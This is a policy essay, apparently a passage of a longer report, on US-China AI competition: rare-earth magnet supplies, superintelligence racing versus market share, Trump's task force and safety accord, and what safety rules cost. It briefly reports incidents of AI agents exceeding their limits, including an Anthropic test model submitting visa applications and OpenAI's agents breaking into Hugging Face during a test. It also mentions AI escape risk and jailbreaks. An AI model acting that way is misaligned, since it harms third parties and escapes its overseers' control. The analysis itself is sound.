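Rare earths are common in the ground but hard to separate from one another. Refineries pass the dissolved ore through hundreds of chemical stages, which produce toxic waste, and China has spent decades getting good at this process. According to International Energy Agency figures cited in Global Rift's *Why the West Can't Quit China's Rare Earths* (2026), China mines about 60% of the rare earths that go into magnets, refines about 91% and makes about 94% of the strongest type of permanent magnet. A new mine in Australia or California therefore does little to reduce a robot maker's dependence on China if the ore still goes there for refining.

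In April 2025, during a tariff dispute with the United States, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and for magnets that contain them. Licences were slow to arrive, and Ford stopped making one of its models in Chicago for a week, while Suzuki halted production of a small car in Japan. Elon Musk said the controls had affected Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, because China wanted assurances that the magnets had no military use.

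Beijing went much further in October 2025, announcing controls on five more rare earths and on related equipment and expertise, and claiming authority over foreign-made products with as little as 0.1% Chinese rare-earth content. Baskaran (2025), in *China's New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains*, called these China's strictest rare-earth controls yet. Trump and Xi met in South Korea weeks later, and Beijing suspended the new rules for a year, before most had taken effect. Even so, some exporters with valid permits held back shipments while they waited for clarity, according to Project Blue's *China to suspend rare earth export controls for one year*.

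The suspension was due to end in November 2026, but on 9 November China extended it to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The April licensing requirements stayed in force throughout. Washington said in October 2025 that China would "effectively eliminate" its controls on critical minerals, but left that claim out of its summary of the May 2026 summit, according to Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *China’s rare earth export controls show little sign of easing*. Benchmark takes the omission to mean that Washington accepts the licences will stay.

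China has a similar arrangement for gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips and weapons. It has paused its general ban on selling these metals to the United States until 27 January 2027 but still bans sales to the American military, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

So far China has used the controls mainly to choose its customers. It exported a record quantity of rare-earth magnets in the first half of 2026 (Hsiao, 2026, *China's magnet exports hit record highs*), but it limited sales to the United States and, from January, to Japan. A blanket cut-off would hurt Chinese exporters and push every country to find other suppliers. Selective limits do China less harm, and the two-month extensions make it hard for foreign robot makers to plan even while magnets are arriving.

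American weapons makers face restrictions from both the American and Chinese governments. The Star's *Pentagon’s tougher China mineral rules risk disrupting US weapons supply* (2026) reports that more than 28,000 components in nearly 1,400 American weapons systems contain four critical minerals whose supply China dominates. The Pentagon wants Chinese material out of these systems, and China already refuses to sell some of it for military use, so contractors need other sources sooner than civilian manufacturers do.

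### Building a supply outside China

Japan has been working longest to reduce its dependence on Chinese rare earths. After China held back rare-earth shipments during a territorial dispute in 2010, Japan lent money to the Australian miner Lynas, built stockpiles and redesigned motors to need less dysprosium. Over more than a decade, China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports fell from about 90% to about 60%, the best record of any large importer. In 2025 Lynas became the first company to produce separated dysprosium on a commercial scale outside China. Japan still makes its own magnets, but the limits since January show that it hasn't escaped Chinese pressure.

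The United States has spent more, and faster. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which runs the country's main rare-earth mine, in California. It also guaranteed the company a minimum price for ten years, because private investors feared that Chinese producers would cut prices until a new rival failed. MP Materials aims to make 10,000 tonnes of magnets a year from about 2028. That would be enough for more than three million humanoids at 3 kilograms each. The 50,000 humanoids that TrendForce forecast for 2026 would need only 150 tonnes. But makers of cars, wind turbines and weapons will want most of the output.

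South Korea is strong in making finished machines but weak in the materials they need. In April 2025, its government formed an alliance of companies and universities to develop humanoid robots and their parts. Hyundai, which owns the American robot maker Boston Dynamics, plans a factory in the United States that can build 30,000 robots a year. It also expects to start using humanoids at its car plant in Georgia in 2028. These plans rely on magnets that South Korea buys mostly from China.

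The European Union's targets for 2030 are to process 40% of the critical raw materials it uses and to get no more than 65% of any of them from a single outside country. A magnet plant that opened in Estonia in September 2025 can initially make 2,000 tonnes a year, a small fraction of what European industry uses.

These efforts remain small beside China's output. Global Rift, again using the International Energy Agency's figures, reports that all the production planned outside China will meet well under a fifth of world demand for rare-earth magnets by 2035. Someone who expects superintelligence around 2030 therefore has to assume either that AI will greatly speed up refinery construction or that the first superintelligence will have to rely on Chinese magnets.

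### The price of a robot without Chinese parts

In 2025 Morgan Stanley estimated that the parts for the second version of Tesla's Optimus would cost about $46,000 with Chinese suppliers and about $131,000 without them. If a factory runs the robot for 4,000 hours a year, about two shifts a day, for five years, the parts cost $2.30 an hour with Chinese suppliers and $6.55 without them. If the robot does half as much work per hour as a person, the top of UBTech's range, the parts cost of replacing an hour of human work doubles to $4.60 or $13.10. These figures leave out assembly, repairs, electricity and supervision, which could add a lot.

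American factory workers earn close to $30 an hour on average, so even the expensive robot might pay for itself in the United States if it were reliable. Where wages are below $13 an hour, only the cheap one could. An American company that avoided Chinese parts could therefore supply American factories, with some protection from imports, but would struggle to sell to most of the world. That price gap should matter more to anyone seeking the largest share of the world market for AI products than to someone who wants robots only for defence.

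A government could afford the extra cost of avoiding Chinese parts. For 100,000 robots, it would be $8.5 billion, less than a fifth of the price of a 1 GW AI data centre. But this estimate assumes that the parts are available, and for magnets the main obstacle is how soon new plants can deliver them.

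## What would a government do differently under each goal?

A government can afford to pay nearly three times the Chinese price for robot parts made elsewhere if it wants the robots for its army, but usually not if it wants to sell them abroad. Many other decisions about AI also depend on the goal, and the table shows what a government would do if it pursued each goal alone.

| Decision | To build superintelligence first | To gain market share |
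|---|---|---|
| Public money | Buy compute and security for a few laboratories | Lend to foreign buyers and help businesses at home adopt AI |
| Secrecy | Hide methods and progress | Publish test results and technical standards, and guard weights and customers' data |
| Foreign researchers | Recruit a few and vet them closely | Admit many, including engineers who work with customers |
| Open-weight release | Forbid it for the strongest models | Encourage it where it wins users from Chinese models |
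| Safety testing | Before a laboratory uses a model for its own research | Before sale, with public results |
| Allies | Ask them to keep supplies from the rival | Sell to them and include their companies in the stack |
| Talks with the rival | Limits on dangerous projects, with inspections | Incidents, standards and trade |
| Power and chip factories | Build more | Build more |

Public money matters less in a race to superintelligence than talk of a Manhattan Project suggests. Spending the same share of GDP as the original project would provide $125 billion a year, which would buy fewer than three 1 GW data centres with their chips. The largest technology companies already spend several times that between them. A state can mostly contribute authority, such as first claim on scarce chips, and protection from spies. A government seeking market share can achieve more with its money because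 customers pay most of the cost. If foreign customers borrowed to buy and failed to repay a tenth of their loans, $1 billion of public money would cover the losses on $10 billion of sales.

Foreign researchers are a harder problem for a government racing to build superintelligence, because it needs both secrecy and talent. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022, 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degrees in China, slightly more than in the United States. Strict vetting would exclude some of these people, who might then work for a rival country. For example, Qian Xuesen, who helped to found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, lost his security clearance in 1950 over alleged communist links, left for China in 1955 and led its missile programme. A government seeking market share would have fewer secrets to protect and would need many more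 engineers. The $100,000 fee that Trump imposed on new H-1B visas for skilled workers in September 2025 served neither goal.

The two goals conflict over open-weight release almost as sharply as over chip sales. If the United States publishes its best weights, China gets them the same day, but if it publishes none, developers in Lagos and Jakarta will build on Chinese models. One compromise is to allow the release of any model no more capable than those already public. An American company that released a model to match a public Chinese one would give little away and might win back some users. But under this rule Chinese developers would decide how soon dangerous abilities became available to everyone.

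The goals also call for safety tests at different times. A company that sells a model has to test it before customers get it. If the main danger is intelligence recursion, the risky moment comes earlier, when a laboratory first uses a new model for AI research, and the public may never see that model.

Some strategies require pursuing both goals. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* discusses a 2024 essay in which Amodei described an "entente" of allied countries that would build AI quickly and keep key chips from their rivals. The entente would offer authoritarian countries a share of AI's economic benefits if they became liberal democracies. That offer has value only if the allies have products that other countries want.

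Under either goal, a government would want more electricity and chip factories, and would protect model weights from theft. A government that can't choose between the goals could start with these measures. But when power or chips run short, officials still have to decide whether the next gigawatt goes to a laboratory's training site or to a cloud company's customers.

### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025, Trump signed the order that launched the Genesis Mission. Beaumont (2025) reported that the order directs the Department of Energy and its national laboratories to work with technology companies and universities on turning government data into scientific discoveries. The order, which Ballotpedia reproduces, describes America as in a race for global dominance in AI and calls the mission "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project".

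The department has 17 national laboratories, and several of them, including Los Alamos, began as part of the original Manhattan Project. The mission is meant to join their supercomputers and decades of experimental records into one platform. For example, researchers looking for an alloy that could survive inside a fusion reactor might train a model on past experiments and have it propose new alloys. Robotic equipment would make and test the most promising ones, and researchers would use the results to improve the model. The order called for the department to identify at least 20 problems for the platform, in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors.

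The Genesis Mission has little else in common with the Manhattan Project. It aims at scientific discoveries and makes no attempt to build superintelligence. It is public, and the White House advertises it on SI.gov as a programme that unites 15 federal agencies. The companies involved keep their own models and still sell them. In December 2025 the department announced more than $320 million of early funding, about 1/400 of what the US would spend today if it devoted the same share of GDP as it did to the Manhattan Project.

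Malmgren (2026), in *AI is Trump's Manhattan Project*, approvingly compares AI to the Manhattan Project, but she describes a struggle over who controls American science. In her account, Trump and his science adviser, Kratsios, want to take that control from an entrenched bureaucracy.

Benson Pham, in Hamiltonian Journal's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, thinks the mission is too narrow. He proposes adding a National AGI Consortium, modelled partly on SEMATECH, which 14 American chip companies formed in the 1980s when they were losing ground to Japan. The companies and the Pentagon each paid half of SEMATECH's $200 million annual budget. Pham's consortium would help companies get electricity and permits, and would pay for research that no single company has enough reason to fund, such as methods for testing AI. Companies would hold most of the seats on its board. The consortium could not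 develop its own AGI products, and Congress would have to renew it every five years.

This would not be a Manhattan Project either, and it would help a government seeking market share about as much as one racing to build superintelligence. SEMATECH is also a weaker precedent than Pham suggests. He credits it with the American chip industry's recovery, but the economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated in 1996 that its members cut their own research spending by around $300 million a year. That suggests the companies saved money by sharing research, and might have done so without a subsidy.

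### The "Super Intelligence Force" and the executives' accord

*Trump plans for AI czar languish ahead of CEO meeting* (Gold, 2026) reported on 29 September that an AI task force was not clearly a White House priority. Five days later Trump announced one, the "Super Intelligence Force", after his new name for AI. It will coordinate the federal effort to keep America ahead in AI, according to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, 2026). It will also consult AI companies, consumers and religious organisations.

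Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the group. The vice chairs are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, also names Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. As of early December, there was no public sign that it had its own budget.

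The group's charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it until 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. According to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, the group asked the president's science advisers to report on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biology and other research with military uses, and control of the models.

Its first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of such incidents. Michael is building a system for laboratories to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards).

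The members disagree about regulation. In *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, Curi (2026) reported that Bessent and Wiles had quietly encouraged some oversight, while Michael was wary of rules that might slow American companies. Kupor said everyone agreed with the president that "we need to win", and added that fixed rules would quickly go out of date.

None of this amounts to a Manhattan Project, since the "Super Intelligence Force" builds no models and commands no laboratories. But its reporting system addresses one complaint behind the proposal for a state project, that Washington might learn of a serious problem at a laboratory after Beijing did. The system would also help a later president who wanted to take over the laboratories, because an intelligence chief would already be receiving their incident reports.

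The US government leaves most safety work to the companies. An executive order of June 2026 asks developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). Taking part is voluntary, and the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) notes that the order rules out compulsory licensing.

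On 29 September, Trump and the heads of SpaceX (which owns the AI developer xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord on AI safety, which Trump called "morally binding". Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The accord had no deadlines until the White House published some on 3 December. By the end of 2026, each company must form a team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By the end of January, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

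The auditors have no deadline, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, and the accord carries no penalties, according to Faisal (2026) in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. Kupor and other officials told Curi that the audits would still have force because a company that misled investors about an audit could face lawsuits under securities law. But securities law protects investors from deception, so a company could go on endangering the public if it disclosed the danger.

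### Talks with Beijing

The United States and China began 2026 with little official contact on AI. They had held one round of talks in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In July 2026 the United Nations brought its 193 member states to Geneva for a first global dialogue on governing AI. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) found that the two countries moved further apart that summer.

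The two governments agreed on more in the autumn. After a summit in September, Washington announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, Axios reported. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", and China said in its account that AI should remain under human control, according to a December column by Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements.

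A channel for discussing AI incidents would be useful to the United States and China whichever goal they pursued. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital during a test, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Beijing might mistake it for an attack by the US government. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent with the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, whose rules for warships operating close together lowered the risk of an accidental clash without limiting the size of either navy.

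Neither government has announced limits on intelligence recursion or inspections of data centres, the measures that matter most if countries are racing to build superintelligence. Bessent's position makes them harder to discuss. According to Transformer, shortly before the Wall Street Journal reported that he might lead talks with China, he wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard.

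### Is competing for market share safer?

Competition for customers gives a rival less reason to attack than a race to superintelligence does. A country that loses market share loses revenue and influence but can win them back, whereas a country whose rival gains a decisive strategic advantage might never recover. When Huawei's telephone networks spread through much of the world, Washington responded with sanctions and pressure on its allies. The dispute was serious but a long way from war.

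Selling a model also lets customers, competitors and academics test it, and many of its faults appear while the harm is still small. Businesses want AI agents that don't delete their records or invent invoices, so a company can win more customers by making its models more reliable.

Market pressure, however, works better against frequent mistakes than rare disasters. Suppose a bank gives an AI agent 10,000 tasks a month. If the agent goes badly wrong once in 1,000 tasks, the bank will see ten failures a month and look for another supplier. If it does so once in 10 million tasks, the bank can expect to wait 83 years for the first failure, but a developer whose agents carry out a billion tasks a day would cause 100 such failures daily across all its customers. Customers also have little reason to punish harm that falls on somebody else. The attack in July, for example, harmed Hugging Face,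 which wasn't running OpenAI's test.

Commercial competition can also encourage haste. Boeing launched its 737 MAX in 2011, months after Airbus had begun selling a more efficient rival, and kept the redesign as quick and cheap as it could. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Airlines care about safety as much as any customer does, but that did not prevent the crashes. Flying is still very safe, thanks in large part to regulators who can ground aircraft, but no American regulator has a comparable general power over AI models.

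People inside the AI companies describe similar pressure. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools needed to pace AI development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Their employers compete for both customers and superintelligence, so the request doesn't show which competition causes the haste, but it suggests that the companies can't easily slow down by themselves.

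### How "beating China" became an argument against rules

American companies were using the race with China as an argument well before ChatGPT. Transformer traces this argument to 2017, when China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year, according to the New Yorker, Sam Altman sought billions of dollars of public money for OpenAI and warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that the warning was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, warned senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind its Chinese competitors.

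Both camps have since used the argument to support opposite policies. Officials under President Biden feared that China would reach AGI first, so they cut off its supply of advanced chips. Under Trump, Sacks cited DeepSeek's success as proof that the president was right to scrap Biden's order on AI safety, while Nvidia argued that America wins by selling its technology to the world. In 2024 a campaign website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that China would take the lead if California passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests for the most powerful models. OpenAI's proposals for Trump's Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times.

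This history shows that the argument has been profitable, but it could still be true. Transformer discloses that it has interests of its own. Its main funder also backed research groups that helped shape Biden's chip controls, though the article criticises the thinking behind those controls.

There is less evidence that Beijing is racing to superintelligence than that China competes hard in AI. The "AI Plus" plan doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer, and China's latest five-year plan says only that the country will explore ways to develop general AI. Pham reads the evidence differently, citing a state-backed institute for general AI in Beijing and the plans of several cities. Those are signs of interest, but they are much smaller in scale than American laboratories' spending.

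Race rhetoric may also make China less cautious. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai when the White House published its Action Plan, which begins by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant at a meeting there told her that this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

### What safety rules would cost the American lead

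The claim that safety rules would lose the race can be roughly checked by estimating what the rules would cost. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander considers laws such as California's SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish safety policies and report dangerous incidents. Two nonprofits that test models have budgets of about $5 million and $15 million a year, so he allows $25 million for a company to do similar work. Training a leading model might soon cost $25 billion or more, so testing would add about 0.1%. People at the laboratories told him that staff time and delay would make the figure about ten times higher, or 1%. He adds another 1% for possible later rules, such as outside audits, which brings the total to about 2%.

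Alexander assumes that America has ten times China's compute, which he thinks is worth a lead of one to two years. Safety rules that cost 2% would reduce the advantage to about 9.8 times. If each doubling of compute is worth the same amount of time, the days lost are

lead in days × log(1 + extra cost) ÷ log(10).

| Change | American compute advantage | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules that add 2% to training costs | 9.8 times | 3 to 6 days |
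| Safety rules that add 10% | 9.1 times | 15 to 30 days |
| Large-scale chip sales to China | about 2 times | 8 to 17 months |

The last row shows how far selling advanced chips to China could shrink the advantage, using an estimate that Alexander takes from the Institute for Progress, a think tank. He finds it odd that some people who oppose safety rules because they fear losing to China also support those sales.

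The American lead is probably shorter than he assumed, since most estimates put Chinese models two to ten months behind. The number of days lost would then be even smaller. But rules that make companies wait could have a larger effect. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes could use up between a fifth of the lead and all of it, depending on how analysts measure the lead. Such a rule gives time for testing, so a government would have to weigh the delay against the danger the rule reduces.

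Some rules could protect the lead. SB 53 requires companies to describe how they secure unreleased weights, and the precautions that stop an AI from escaping a data centre can also keep spies out. Alexander thinks rules on the users of AI are more likely to help China. His example is a 2024 Colorado law that required schools, hospitals and businesses to assess every year whether AI used in their decisions discriminated against people. The cost of complying falls on thousands of small organisations and slows diffusion, so it should worry a government seeking market share more than one racing to superintelligence.

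### Selling in public, racing in private

A government can seek market share while its laboratories use the revenue to pursue superintelligence. The United States is already close to this. Krishnan, who said the metric was market share, has dismissed imminent AGI as "a distraction", while the companies whose products he wanted to export are automating their own research. Chips that serve customers during the day can run automated researchers at night, so a larger market share speeds up the race to superintelligence.

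Foreign governments would struggle to tell which goal a country was pursuing, since the same data centres can serve both. If Chinese leaders came to fear that the United States would gain a decisive strategic advantage, an American promise to compete only for customers would do little to reassure them.

Americans face the same problem with China, where DeepSeek and Alibaba pursue AGI while the State Council promotes AI in factories and clinics. Transformer notes that Beijing has made no concerted move to gather the country's compute in one place, which a serious state project would need. Such a move would be a useful warning sign, but watching for it would miss a private company that reached intelligence recursion with its own chips.

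More openness about work inside laboratories would help. Auditors could report how much of a company's compute goes to automated AI research, and a government could require tests before a laboratory uses a new model for that work. The June order asks for a review only before release, so a company that kept its best model for its own researchers could avoid the review. The accord's published deadlines let each company set its own internal standards and don't mention automated research.
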